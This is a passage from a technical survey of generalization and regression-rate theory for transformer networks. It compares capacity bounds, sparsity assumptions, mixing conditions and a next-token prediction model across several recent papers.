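The constants make the inequality useless at ordinary sample sizes, although they do not affect the exponent. For D = 8, β = B = 1 and σ = 0.1, the third term alone is about $1629\,m^{-1/5}$, which stays above 1 until m reaches about $10^{16}$. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of at most 1.

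### Balancing the two terms

Suppose a network with approximation error ε has capacity of order $\varepsilon^{-pD/\beta}$, where p depends on how the proof bounds the capacity. Setting the two terms equal gives

$$\varepsilon^2=\frac{\varepsilon^{-pD/\beta}}{m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon=m^{-\beta/(2\beta+pD)},$$

and the excess risk is of order

$$m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+pD)}.$$

This is the minimax rate when p = 1, but when p = 2 it is the minimax rate for functions of 2D variables. A loose capacity bound therefore slows the rate as much as doubling the number of inputs would.

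The transformers of Lai and Sun, Shi and Liao, Jiao and colleagues, and He and colleagues are all about the same size. The first three have on the order of $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ parameters, and the last has on the order of $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ blocks of fixed width. Their regression rates still differ widely because $p$ ranges from 1 to 4.

### Capacity from the size of the weights

Rounding the weights, as in the count of bits per weight, also gives a cover of the network class. If no weight exceeds B and the output changes by at most Λ per unit change in the weights, each weight needs about 2BΛ/r values for a cover of radius r. The covering-number lemma of Lai and Sun applies this count separately to the embedding, the feedforward parts and the attention layers, because their weights have different limits:

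$$\text{covering number}\;\le\;\Big(\frac{2B_E\Lambda}{r}\Big)^{N_E}\Big(\frac{2B_F\Lambda}{r}\Big)^{N_F}\Big(\frac{2B_A\Lambda}{r}\Big)^{N_A}.$$

Here $N_E$, $N_F$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of weights in the three parts, and $B_E$, $B_F$ and $B_A$ bound the size of those weights. Only $N_F$ grows as ε shrinks.

Most of the work goes into bounding Λ. For K attention layers and feedforward parts of depth L and width W, the bound contains the factor

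$$W^{(L-1)(K^2+3K+3)}\,B_F^{\,L(K^2+3K+3)} .$$

The powers of L arise as they do in feedforward networks, where each layer can magnify a change by a factor of about $WB_F$. The K² comes from attention. Attention scores are products of two token vectors, so an attention layer's sensitivity grows with the square of the size of its inputs. Each feedforward part can enlarge those inputs by a factor of $(WB_F)^L$, so later attention layers can be much more sensitive than earlier ones. Multiplying the sensitivities of all K layers gives an exponent of order K²L.

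The bound on Λ is enormous, but only its logarithm enters the metric entropy. Lai and Sun use T attention layers, so

$$\log\Lambda\;\lesssim\;(T^2+3T+3)\,L\,\log(WB_F).$$

If T is fixed, the first factor is a constant. The depth L is of order log(1/ε), and W and $B_F$ are powers of 1/ε, so their logarithms are of that order too. The total is of order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$ per weight, and the entropy is of order

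$$\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}\,(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2 .$$

So p = 1. With $\varepsilon=m^{-\beta/(2\beta+D)}$, Lai and Sun obtain an excess risk of order

$$m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}(\log m)^2$$

with probability at least $1-2\exp(-m^{D/(2\beta+D)})$. This is the minimax rate up to the logarithms, for every β > 0. The proof uses their worst-case approximation theorem, so the inputs can have any distribution on the cube. It also relies on a cap on the number of feedforward weights.

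The "constant" $T^2+3T+3$ grows quadratically with the number of tokens $T$, from 31 for four tokens to about a million for a thousand. With four tokens of two features each, β = 1, ε = 0.1 and feedforward parts of, say, ten layers, log Λ is about 41,000, ignoring the hidden constants in W and $B_F$. Each weight therefore contributes about 41,000 to the entropy bound, and the estimation term is uninformative unless there are more than 41,000 samples per weight.

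Most of the dependence on T can be avoided. A single attention layer can copy all the coordinates into every token, and a linear map can then identify the cell. With K = 1, the factor $K^2+3K+3$ is 7 for every sequence length, and the remaining direct dependence of log Λ on T is logarithmic. However, the exponent of the rate still depends on the dimension D = dT, which grows with the sequence length.

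Shi and Liao also obtain p = 1, with only two blocks and no cap on the number of nonzero weights. Their largest weight is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-2D/\beta}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Because the depth does not grow, log Λ is of order log(1/ε) rather than its square, which fits their bound of order

$$m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}\log m$$

for β at most 1. The number of tokens grows with the sample, however, since this network uses one token per centre. With D = 8, β = 1 and a million samples, the balance calls for on the order of 63,000 tokens per input, before constants.

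Those constants are large. For functions of eight variables with Lipschitz constant 1, the approximation theorem applies only to errors of at most 1/e, and even at that error its bound on the number of parameters is about $2.5\times10^{16}$. The upper bound on the estimation error is uninformative unless the sample size exceeds that number.

When the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension $D_0$, Shi and Liao replace $D$ with $D_0$ in the rate. For a Lipschitz function on a circle, the exponent is 2/3, so halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as much data, wherever the circle lies in the surrounding space. The centres are trainable weights, so the statistician does not have to know the manifold, only roughly how large a network it requires.

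### Capacity without a limit on the weights

The covering-number lemma is no help if the weights can be arbitrarily large. The VC dimension offers another route, because a predictor's training error depends only on its values at the m sample points. A class of VC dimension V can label m points in at most $(em/V)^V$ ways when m is at least V. With V = 10 and m = 1,000, this is about $10^{24}$ labellings out of a possible $10^{301}$. A similar count for real-valued functions shows that the metric entropy on the sample is at most of order V log m, whatever the size of the weights. (Strictly, V must then be the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension with an adjustable threshold at each point.)

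Jiao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on regression, follow this route with a network of fixed depth. The general theorem they use for programs that evaluate exponentials bounds the VC dimension by a multiple of N². Since N is of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$, the excess risk is at most of order

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{(\log m)^3}{m}\,\varepsilon^{-2D/\beta}.$$

So p = 2, and the rate is $m^{-\beta/(\beta+D)}$ up to logarithmic factors. Two of the three logarithmic factors come from clipping the predictor at a level of order log m. Because this level grows with m, we don't need to know a bound on f in advance.

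In the network of He and colleagues, the width is fixed and the number of blocks K grows. They bound the VC dimension by a multiple of K⁴, so the estimation error is of order K⁴/m times a logarithm. With K of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ this means p = 4, and the excess risk is of order

$$m^{-\beta/(\beta+2D)}\log m,$$

plus twice the optimisation error.

The next table compares the four results for β = 1 and D = 8 (for example, four tokens with two features each). The rates omit logarithmic factors.

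| Work | Weights | Capacity | Rate | Exponent of 1/m | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Sun | at most a power of 1/ε | $N(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$ | $m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$ | 1/5 | 32 times |
| Shi and Liao | at most a power of 1/ε, up to a logarithm | $N\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$ | 1/5 | 32 times |
| Jiao and colleagues | unlimited | $N^2$ | $m^{-\beta/(\beta+D)}$ | 1/9 | 512 times |
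| He and colleagues | unlimited | $K^4$ | $m^{-\beta/(\beta+2D)}$ | 1/17 | 131,072 times |

These are upper bounds, so the table does not imply that one network learns more slowly than another. The gap between the bounds widens for smoother targets, because only Lai and Sun's theorem uses smoothness above 1. At β = 4 its exponent is 1/2, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

Lai and Sun's bound has a better exponent than that of He and colleagues, but two logarithms instead of one. If all hidden constants were equal, it would become the smaller bound only after about three billion samples, and both bounds would still be above 1 at that point.

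A loose capacity bound also distorts the recommended network size. For a million samples, ignoring constants, the balance gives about 63,000 parameters for Lai and Sun, a hidden width of about 460 for Jiao and colleagues, and 26 blocks for He and colleagues. With four tokens of two features each, the construction by He and colleagues needs more than 2,000 blocks just to divide each axis into two cells, and their formula gives that many only when the sample reaches about $10^{14}$. They say that their relation between depth and sample size provides crucial guidance for designing transformers in practice, but the formula minimises an upper bound on the risk, and the depth that minimises the risk itself may be very different.

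### Can the slower rates be improved?

Both papers attribute the shortfall to their capacity bounds. For ReLU networks and hard attention, the VC dimension at fixed depth grows only linearly with N, up to a logarithmic factor. Jiao and colleagues leave open whether the growth is actually quadratic with softmax attention.

The VC bound, although quadratic, gives a better guarantee for this network than the covering-number lemma would. The network's contextual codes can be so close together, and its weights therefore so large, that the lemma would give an entropy of about $\varepsilon^{-(5D+1)/\beta}$. For β = 1 and D = 8, the exponent in the resulting risk bound would be 2/43, and halving the bound would take about three million times as much data.

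Using whole-number codes for the cells solves the problem without a better bound on VC dimension, because the lookup layer then needs weights no larger than a power of 1/ε. At fixed depth, Λ is also at most a power of 1/ε, so the entropy is of order N log(1/ε) and p falls from 2 to 1. A softmax transformer with a grid and a lookup table should therefore reach the minimax rate for β at most 1, as Shi and Liao's does. Jiao and colleagues miss the optimal exponent because they combine very close codes with a general bound for exponentials, not because they use a lookup table.

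The rate of He and colleagues can improve in two steps. Their K⁴ bound on the VC dimension comes from a general theorem. Jiao and colleagues use a finer version of that theorem, which counts exponentials separately from other operations. If attention is switched off in every block except the one that needs it, the finer version gives a VC dimension of order K², so p = 2 and the exponent is 1/9 instead of 1/17.

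The other step is to store the table in the digits of the weights. A deep network of fixed width can then reach error ε with only about $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$ blocks. Its capacity K² is of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$, so p = 1 and the exponent is 1/5. Extremely precise weights don't worsen estimation here, because the VC dimension limits how many different labellings the network can produce.

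### Bounds that depend on norms

Capacity can also be bounded using the norms of the weight matrices, with little dependence on the number of parameters. For example, for linear predictors $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ where $w$ has Euclidean norm at most $B$ and the inputs have norm at most 1, the metric entropy on a sample at radius $r$ is at most of order $(B/r)^2$, up to a logarithm. For $B = 10$ and $r = 0.1$, $(B/r)^2$ is 10,000, whether $w$ has a hundred thousand entries or a billion.

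Attention suits such bounds well because its sensitivity to changes in the scores does not grow with the number of tokens. If every score changes by at most r, the softmax weights change by at most r in total, so the attention output, a weighted average of the values, changes by at most r times the length of the largest value vector. A longer sequence affects the entropy only because the cover has to work for all mT tokens in the sample instead of m, which adds a logarithm of T.

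Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022) proved a bound of this kind in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. Jiao and colleagues cite it for a sample complexity that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. Trauger and Tewari (2023) removed the logarithmic dependence in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. In Lai and Sun's proof, by contrast, the entire entropy is multiplied by $T^2+3T+3$.

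The drawback is that norms enter as powers instead of logarithms. An entropy of $(B/r)^2$ leads to an estimation error v that solves $v=B^2/(vm)$, so v is of order $B/\sqrt m$. If B doubles, keeping the same error takes four times as much data, whereas in the covering-number lemma doubling B adds only a constant to the entropy per weight. In a deep network, the norms of successive layers typically multiply.

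This dependence on the norm greatly weakens the bounds for the Hölder constructions, whose weights must grow as ε shrinks. Shi and Liao's largest weight can be of order $\varepsilon^{-16}$ for β = 1 and D = 8. Even if a norm-based bound grew only linearly with this weight and ignored all the others, balancing ε² against $\varepsilon^{-16}/\sqrt m$ would give an excess risk of $m^{-1/18}$. Halving the bound would then take 262,144 times as much data, compared with 32 times at the minimax rate. The true norm may be smaller than this upper limit, but no norm-based argument can beat the minimax rate over the Hölder class.

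Norm-based bounds are more useful for targets that attention can represent with small weights. Suppose the output depends on the token with the highest score, and that score always exceeds the others by at least 1. Multiplying the scores by log(100T) makes softmax give the other tokens together less than 1% of the weight, and this factor is only 18.4 for a million tokens. The required norm therefore grows only logarithmically with the input length T, so a norm-based bound can remain useful when the rate $m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+dT)}$ is too slow to be. Such a bound controls only the estimation error, and bounding the approximation error still requires a separate proof that some network with small norms is close to the target.

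### What the regression theorems assume

The theorems of Lai and Sun, Shi and Liao, and Jiao and colleagues concern the exact empirical risk minimiser. He and colleagues allow for an optimisation error, but this error must shrink at least as fast as whichever of these rates is to be preserved.

The right network size depends on β, which is unknown in practice. Suppose D = 8 and the true smoothness is 1. If the statistician assumes β = 1/2, then $N=m^{8/9}$ and the estimation error N/m is $m^{-1/9}$, so the exponent falls to 1/9 from the 1/5 achieved with the correct β. If the statistician assumes β = 2, then $N=m^{2/3}$ and the squared approximation error $N^{-1/4}$ is $m^{-1/6}$. In this example, the bounds are worse for a network that is too large than for one that is too small. The usual remedy is to compare several sizes on held-out data.

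Lai and Sun also set the clipping level B equal to the Hölder norm of the target, so computing their estimator requires that norm or an upper bound on it. Jiao and colleagues need neither, but they require the inputs to have a bounded density because their proof starts from an approximation error averaged over the cube. The paper by He and colleagues states no such condition, although its approximation theorem also bounds only an average error.

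All the inputs are bounded. A finite grid cannot cover an unbounded space, so unbounded features, such as Gaussian ones, would require an additional argument about rare large values. The rates in the table are for independent samples, although Jiao and colleagues also treat dependent data.

The length T of the data sequence is also fixed. The number of tokens in Shi and Liao's network grows with the sample size, but the number of input coordinates does not. For two features per token and β = 1, the minimax exponent 1/(1 + T) is 1/5 for four tokens, 1/9 for eight and 1/101 for a hundred. The constants omitted from the rates also depend on T. A theorem for fixed T therefore gives no guarantee when sequence length grows with the sample size.

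## Sparse and dense network classes

Achieving the minimax rate requires a network class whose capacity grows no faster than about $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$. An approximating network may need only that many nonzero weights, but its weight matrices can have far more entries. Theorists introduced sparsity constraints to exclude networks in which more of those entries are nonzero.

Local constructions leave most weights at zero. Suppose a network handles each of 10,000 cells with its own subnetwork, five units wide, and runs the subnetworks in parallel. Each layer then has 50,000 units, and the weight matrix between consecutive layers has 2.5 billion entries. Because the subnetworks are not connected to each other, at most 250,000 of these entries, or one in 10,000, are nonzero.

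### Counting sparse networks

Let N be the number of available weights and Q a cap on the number of nonzero ones. To cover the class, we choose the Q positions that may be nonzero and then round the values in those positions. There are at most $(eN/Q)^Q$ ways to choose the positions. With B and Λ again bounding the weights and the output's sensitivity to them, each value needs about 2BΛ/r options. Taking logarithms gives

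$$\text{metric entropy at radius } r\;\le\; Q\log\frac{eN}{Q}+Q\log\Big(\frac{2B\Lambda}{r}+1\Big).$$

The first term accounts for not knowing in advance which weights are nonzero. With a million available weights, Q = 3,000, B = 1 and Λ/r = 10⁶, each nonzero weight adds 6.8 to the entropy for its position and 14.5 for its value. The total is about 64,000, compared with 14.5 million if all the weights can vary.

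Since N appears only inside a logarithm, making the layers much wider than necessary increases the bound only slightly. In *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, Ou and Bölcskei (2024) prove upper and lower bounds on covering numbers that match up to constants for both sparse and fully connected ReLU networks with bounded weights.

Schmidt-Hieber's class for compositional functions has depth of order log m and a cap Q of order $m\phi_m\log m$, where $\phi_m$ is the rate without logarithms. The count above explains the factor $(\log m)^3$ in his bound. One logarithm comes from the cap and two come from log Λ, which is of order depth times the logarithm of the width. For a Lipschitz function of eight variables and a million samples, ignoring constants, each hidden layer has 63,000 units, so a single matrix between two hidden layers has 4 billion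 entries, while the cap is 870,000.

### Training does not look for sparse networks

The empirical risk minimiser in a sparse class is the network with the lowest training error over all allowed patterns of nonzero weights. There are more than $10^{8800}$ ways to place 3,000 nonzero weights among a million positions, and ordinary training does not search through them. Gradient descent adjusts every weight, and almost none ends at exactly zero. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, shrinks weights but does not set them to zero. The trained network therefore usually lies outside the sparse class, so the theorem does not bound its risk, even if it fits the training data well.

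*On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression estimates* (Kohler and Langer, 2021) answers this objection for feedforward networks. It obtains similar rates for compositional functions without limiting the number of nonzero weights. Either the depth is of order log m and the width grows with the sample size, or the width is fixed and the depth grows.

The wide version works because a lookup table can fill a matrix completely. Suppose the table has 10,000 values. We divide the cube into 100 coarse cells and each coarse cell into 100 fine ones, and store the values in a 100 × 100 matrix A with one column per coarse cell. The network computes a vector u with a 1 for the coarse cell that contains x and zeros elsewhere, and a similar vector v for the position of the fine cell within it. The product Au is the column of 100 values for that coarse cell. If all values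 lie between 0 and 1, the sum

$$\sum_{j=1}^{100}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((Au)_j+v_j-1\big)$$

returns the one that v selects. As usual, steep ramps replace the jumps in u and v. Kohler and Langer use a two-level grid of this kind with Taylor polynomials in place of constants.

The width now only needs to be of order $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$, the square root of the number of cells, so a full matrix has about $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ entries. In the example with a million samples, the width falls from 63,000 to about 250. Local approximation therefore does not require sparsity, although particular constructions use it.

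### How the transformer papers count weights

For targets with smoothness $\bar\beta$, the explicit cap of Takakura and Suzuki permits a fraction of nonzero feedforward weights of order $\varepsilon^{1/\bar\beta}$, or about 1% for $\bar\beta=1$ and ε = 0.01. With feedforward parts of depth L, their bound on the metric entropy is of order

$$K^3L\,(Q+Hw^2)\,\log\!\Big(\frac{wHLWB}{r}\Big).$$

The cap applies only to the feedforward parts. The term $Hw^2$ counts all the attention weights, but there are few of these. Without the cap, $W^2L$ would replace $Q$, and balancing the errors would give an exponent of $\bar\beta/(\bar\beta+1)$ instead of $2\bar\beta/(2\bar\beta+1)$. For $\bar\beta=1$, that is 1/2 instead of 2/3.

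Lai and Sun are less explicit. They define a feedforward part with full W × W matrices between hidden layers, but their network class separately limits the number of feedforward weights to $N_F$, which is only of order W.

One can read $N_F$ as a limit on the number of nonzero weights, whose positions are unknown. Under that reading, the covering-number lemma omits the term for choosing the positions. This omission doesn't change the rate, because the term adds order log(1/ε) per weight and the bound already contains $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$ per weight.

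The architecture is better read as having layers of unequal width, because the one wide layer in the last feedforward part sits between layers whose width does not depend on ε. For two tokens with two features each, β = 2 and ten cells per side, the average-error construction has about 200,000 units in the wide layer and at most 310 in any other layer of that part. The two matrices next to the wide layer have about 124 million entries in total, while a matrix between two layers of 200,000 units would have 40 billion. The first feedforward part has two adjacent layers of order $\varepsilon^{-1/\beta}$ units, but a full matrix between them has only order $\varepsilon^{-2/\beta}$ entries, which is no more than $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ when D is at least 2. If we fix these widths in advance, every weight can be free and we don't need to search for a sparse pattern.

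The unequal widths are essential to this argument. The following derivation, which is not in Lai and Sun's paper, shows what happens if every layer of the last part has width $W=\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ and all its matrices are full. We replace $N_F$ by $W^2L$ in their lemma. With L of order log(1/ε), the entropy becomes

$$\varepsilon^{-2D/\beta}\,(\log(1/\varepsilon))^3 .$$

Balancing the errors then gives the rate $m^{-\beta/(\beta+D)}$ up to logarithmic factors, the same slower rate that Jiao and colleagues obtain from their quadratic bound on the VC dimension.

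A more careful count would not recover the loss. Ou and Bölcskei show that the entropy of fully connected ReLU networks with weights up to B lies between two constant multiples of

$$W^2L\,\log\frac{(W+1)^LB^L}{r}$$

when W and L are at least 60. By Lai and Sun's copying lemma, the dense transformer class contains such networks, so its entropy is at least as large. This does not prove that the fitted transformer predicts badly, only that an entropy bound for the whole class cannot give the minimax rate at this width.

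A fully dense transformer can avoid the problem if it is narrower. If the feedforward part after the copying step uses Kohler and Langer's two-level table, the width is $\varepsilon^{-D/(2\beta)}$. The entropy of the dense class is then of order $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}(\log(1/\varepsilon))^3$, provided the weights are at most a power of 1/ε. For inputs with bounded density, this gives the rate $m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}(\log m)^3$ for every β, with no cap and no layers of unequal width. This result too is derived from existing results, not a published theorem.

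The difficulty also disappears in a transformer whose feedforward layers have one hidden layer and whose embedding length w is fixed. Each hidden unit then connects only to the w entries of a token, so the parameter count grows linearly with W. It also grows linearly with the number of heads, because heads in the same layer do not connect to one another. Shi and Liao use this in a construction where each centre adds one head of size 2, with 8(D + 4) weights, and one token, with D + 4 weights in the positional encoding and D + 4 in the readout. The n centres therefore contribute the term 10n(D + 4) to their parameter count.

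Their class is dense, and with n tokens its metric entropy is at most

$$N\log\frac{1224256\;n^4\,w^{22}B^{26}}{r}.$$

For four tokens of two features each, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is about 1,100 for Shi and Liao's network, ignoring the hidden constants in n and B, and 41,000 for Lai and Sun's network with ten-layer feedforward parts. The difference comes mainly from depth, since Shi and Liao use only two blocks with one hidden layer each. Their theorem is therefore the most direct answer to the objection about training, but it only covers β at most 1.

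Practical transformers increase w as they grow. The original model of Vaswani and colleagues had w = 512 and W = 2,048, and doubling both quadruples the number of feedforward weights. The linear count therefore results from the theory's choice to keep w fixed as the network grows.

### Limiting the norm instead of the number of weights

Even the theorems for dense networks require fewer parameters than samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, while many networks in use have more. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of the weights rather than their number, so layers can have any number of units. It measures size by κ, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, with a small adjustment for biases. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

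The product of the layers' norms suits ReLU networks because, without biases, multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by it changes neither the function nor the product. Weight decay also controls the product indirectly. For a fixed number of layers, a bound on the sum of the squared norms implies a bound on their product, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

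For Hölder functions with β = s + λ, Huang and colleagues prove a worst-case error of order

$$\kappa^{-2\beta/(2+D(L+1))},\qquad L=2\lceil\log_2(D+s)\rceil+2,$$

where L is the depth. The width must be at least $\varepsilon^{-(D/\beta+1/2)}$, up to constants, but any larger width works equally well. Yarotsky's method for approximating squares uses many layers, which would make the product of norms large. Huang and colleagues use wide, shallow networks for this step, which keeps the norm independent of the width.

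The exponent is small. For β = 1 and D = 8, the depth is 8 and the error is of order $\kappa^{-1/37}$, so halving the error requires a norm budget $2^{37}$ times as large. Composition improves the rate considerably. For the binary tree on eight inputs with Lipschitz steps, their theorem gives $\kappa^{-1/18}$, but the exponent shrinks as the tree gets taller and is 1/60 for 1,024 inputs. In Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, the exponent for a Lipschitz binary tree is 1/2 regardless of its height.

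Huang and colleagues also bound the excess risk, and the sample size they require grows exponentially with the number of inputs per step instead of D. A rough calculation indicates what a norm constraint costs. If the estimation error is of order $\kappa/\sqrt m$, as standard norm-based arguments give for a fixed depth, balancing it against the squared approximation error yields these figures:

| Target with β = 1 | Exponent of 1/m from the norm calculation | Data needed to halve the bound | Data needed at the minimax rate |
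|---|---|---|---|
| Function of 8 inputs, no structure | 1/39 | 550 billion times | 32 times |
| Binary tree on 8 inputs | 1/20 | 1 million times | 4 times |

A sharper analysis might improve these exponents. The bound also requires κ to be small, but κ can be very large. A random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,024, a common initialization, has Frobenius norm of about 32. Ten such layers give κ of about $10^{15}$, and $\kappa/\sqrt m$ stays above 1 until m reaches about $10^{30}$. Unless training shrinks these norms greatly, the bound is vacuous for such a network.

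The theorems cover only ReLU feedforward networks. Like Schmidt-Hieber's, they carry over to a transformer whose attention weights are frozen to copy the input. Training the attention weights as well requires a separate norm-based bound, because softmax lacks ReLU's scaling property. Multiplying the tokens by a constant c multiplies their attention scores by c² and so changes the attention weights.

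### Sparse attention and sparse functions

Huang and colleagues use dense networks. The word "sparse" in their title describes the target function, whose steps each depend on few variables. But in work on transformers, "sparse" often means that each token attends to only a few others.

Sparse attention is mainly a way to save computation. Full attention on 1,000 tokens compares a million pairs, while a window that contains each token and its two neighbours needs about 3,000. Yun and colleagues extended their universal approximation theorem to sparse attention in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough* (2020). They prove that, for a sequence of T tokens, order T connections per attention layer are enough, provided that information from every token can reach every other token over several layers. The number of layers this takes depends on the pattern. Information needs 999 layers to cross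 the 1,000-token sequence with the three-token window, but only two if all tokens exchange information with one central token.

Their theorem gives no rate, but one follows easily for regression. The readout uses a single token, so only that token needs to attend to all T tokens. If every other token attends only to itself, there are 2T − 1 connections in total. Lai and Sun's copying step still works for the readout token, and the rates for Hölder and compositional functions do not change.

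Sparse attention removes connections between tokens but no weights, because the same query, key and value matrices are applied to every pair. It therefore does not by itself reduce the parameter count or the entropy bound. Takakura and Suzuki's bound, for example, depends on the cap on nonzero weights but not on the length of the attention window.

Sparsity of the target function, by contrast, can improve the best rate achievable by any estimator. Kohler and Langer's results show that estimating a sparse target does not require a sparse network, and Schmidt-Hieber's theorem for sparse networks also covers a Hölder function that depends on all D inputs at once.

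Huang and colleagues argue that the sparse-target assumption is very broad, because every function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently has a sparse compositional representation. However, this representation may have many levels, and the exponent in their rate worsens with each one. A useful rate therefore requires a representation with few levels and smooth steps, which efficient computability does not guarantee.

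## Dependent data, next-token prediction and in-context regression

The regression rates so far apply to independent samples of one unknown function, but transformers rarely work under those conditions. Successive points of a time series depend on one another, and a language model must adapt to each new text, often by following examples in the prompt. Theorems now cover all these situations, and in some of their proofs attention does more than collect the input.

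### Observations that depend on one another

In their 2025 paper on regression, Jiao and colleagues also consider a single time series $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with d features per observation. The task is to predict a response from the last T observations. The training inputs are the overlapping windows $x_1$ to $x_T$, $x_2$ to $x_{T+1}$, and so on. Neighbouring windows share T − 1 observations, so the inputs are dependent even if the observations are independent.

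The theorem assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time, and β-mixing, meaning that the past gradually loses its influence. The β in this name is unrelated to smoothness, so the mixing coefficient is written b(k) here. For each possible past, there is a largest change that knowing this past makes to the probability of any event at least k steps in the future, and b(k) is the average of this largest change over all possible pasts.

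Suppose each day repeats the previous day's weather, wet or dry, with probability 0.9. If today is wet, the probability that it is wet k days from now is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.8)^k$, while the long-run probability is 1/2. So $b(k)=\tfrac12(0.8)^k$, which is 0.4 after one day, 0.05 after ten days and 0.006 after twenty.

This is geometric mixing, where b(k) is at most a constant times $e^{-ck^r}$ for some positive c and r. Algebraic mixing is slower, with b(k) at most a constant times $k^{-r}$. For β at most 1, Jiao and colleagues bound the excess risk by

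$$m^{-\beta/(\beta+D)}(\log m)^{3+1/r}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m^{-r\beta/((r+2)\beta+(r+1)D)}(\log m)^3$$

for geometric and algebraic mixing respectively.

Blocking, a standard device for dependent data, explains both exponents. Cut the series into blocks of length a and keep every other block. The remaining m/a blocks (up to a factor of two) are almost independent, and treating them as fully independent adds an error of about (m/a)·b(a). Under geometric mixing, blocks of length $(\log m)^{1/r}$, up to a constant, make this error negligible, so the sample loses only a logarithmic factor. Under algebraic mixing, a has to be a power of m. If the exponent for independent data is p, the best choice of a changes it to

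$$\frac{rp}{p+r+1}.$$

The following table gives the results for β = 1 and D = 8, ignoring logarithms.

| Dependence | Exponent of 1/m | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None, or geometric mixing | 1/9 | 512 times |
| Algebraic mixing, r = 10 | 1/10 | 1,024 times |
| Algebraic mixing, r = 2 | 1/14 | 16,384 times |
| Algebraic mixing, r = 1 | 1/19 | 524,288 times |

Dependence that fades geometrically therefore does not change the exponent. The extra factor $(\log m)^{1/r}$ is about 14 for a million observations and r = 1.

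The value p = 1/9 in the first row comes from the loose bound on the VC dimension, not from the dependence. Jiao and colleagues note that the minimax rate for independent data remains optimal for certain mixing sequences, and that recurrent networks reach it under geometric mixing. With the minimax value p = 1/5, the blocking formula gives 1/8 for r = 2, which matches the rate they quote for recurrent networks under algebraic mixing. A transformer class with a tighter capacity bound, such as Lai and Sun's, should do equally well, since blocking does not depend on the architecture.

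Mixing is a doubtful assumption for text. If a document keeps to one topic, its first words carry information about its last words no matter how long the document is, so b(k) does not tend to zero.

### Predicting the next token

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, build the persistent part of a document into the statistical model. Their data are m independent documents, each with T + 1 tokens from a vocabulary of V possible tokens. The probability that the next token is v is proportional to

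$$\exp\big(g(\text{last } r_1\text{ tokens})^\top\phi(v)+h(\text{last } r_2\text{ tokens})^\top\psi(v)\big).$$

Here φ and ψ are unknown embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors of length $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the functions g and h take the preceding tokens as input through the same embeddings. The function g is common to all documents and represents general features of the language, while each document has its own h, which represents the context. After "the weather was", g might make adjectives more likely than verbs, while h makes "stormy" more likely in a story about sailing.

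Without such structure, the next token can only be predicted from counts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so most pairs never occur in a given document, and counts give no estimate of what would follow them there. Kong and colleagues instead assume that similar tokens have similar embeddings and that g and h are Hölder functions. The function g has smoothness $\beta_1$ and $D_1=d_1r_1$ input variables. The function h has smoothness $\beta_2\le1$, and its inputs lie in a space of dimension $D_2=(d_2-1)r_2$ because the vectors ψ(v) have length one.

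The network takes the first T tokens of a document and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. The excess risk is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true to the predicted probability of the next token.

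The network class uses softmax and keeps the residual connections around attention but not those around the feedforward parts. The hidden width grows like $m^{D_1/(2(2\beta_1+D_1))}$, while the depth, the number of heads, the embedding length and the largest weight are at most powers of logarithms. All weights can be nonzero. For the empirical risk minimiser in this class, the excess risk is at most, up to logarithmic factors,

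$$\frac Vm+m^{-2\beta_1/(2\beta_1+D_1)}+T^{-2\beta_2/(2\beta_2+D_2)}+V^{-2\beta_2/(d_2-1)} .$$

The first term is the error from learning the embeddings, and the second is the usual nonparametric rate for learning g from m documents. The third is the error from learning h. Every document has a new h, which the network can learn only from the T tokens it has just read, so more training documents do not reduce this term. The last term arises because the vocabulary is a finite set of points.

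How much a longer document helps depends strongly on the dimension of the context. If $\beta_2=1$, $d_2=3$ and $r_2=2$, the third term is $T^{-1/3}$, and halving it requires a document eight times as long. If $d_2=10$ and $r_2=5$ instead, the term is $T^{-2/47}$, and halving it requires a document about 12 million times as long. For V = 50,000, the same change in $d_2$ and $r_2$ raises the last term from 0.00002 to 0.09.

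As in Takakura and Suzuki's theorem, the metric entropy bound does not contain T, so a longer document does not make estimation harder.

The approximating network learns h in the following steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the embeddings of the preceding tokens into each position. The positional encoding combines several circles that turn at different speeds, so the attention weights need to grow only like a power of log T. With a single circle they would have to grow like a power of T.
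2. At each position s, a feedforward part computes g and divides $\psi(x_s)$ by $\exp(g^\top\phi(x_s))$. This cancels the influence of g on how often each token appears.
3. The second attention layer compares the current context with all earlier ones, and averages the corrected vectors of the tokens that followed similar contexts.
4. The last feedforward part rescales the average to the length of h, which the model assumes to be constant.

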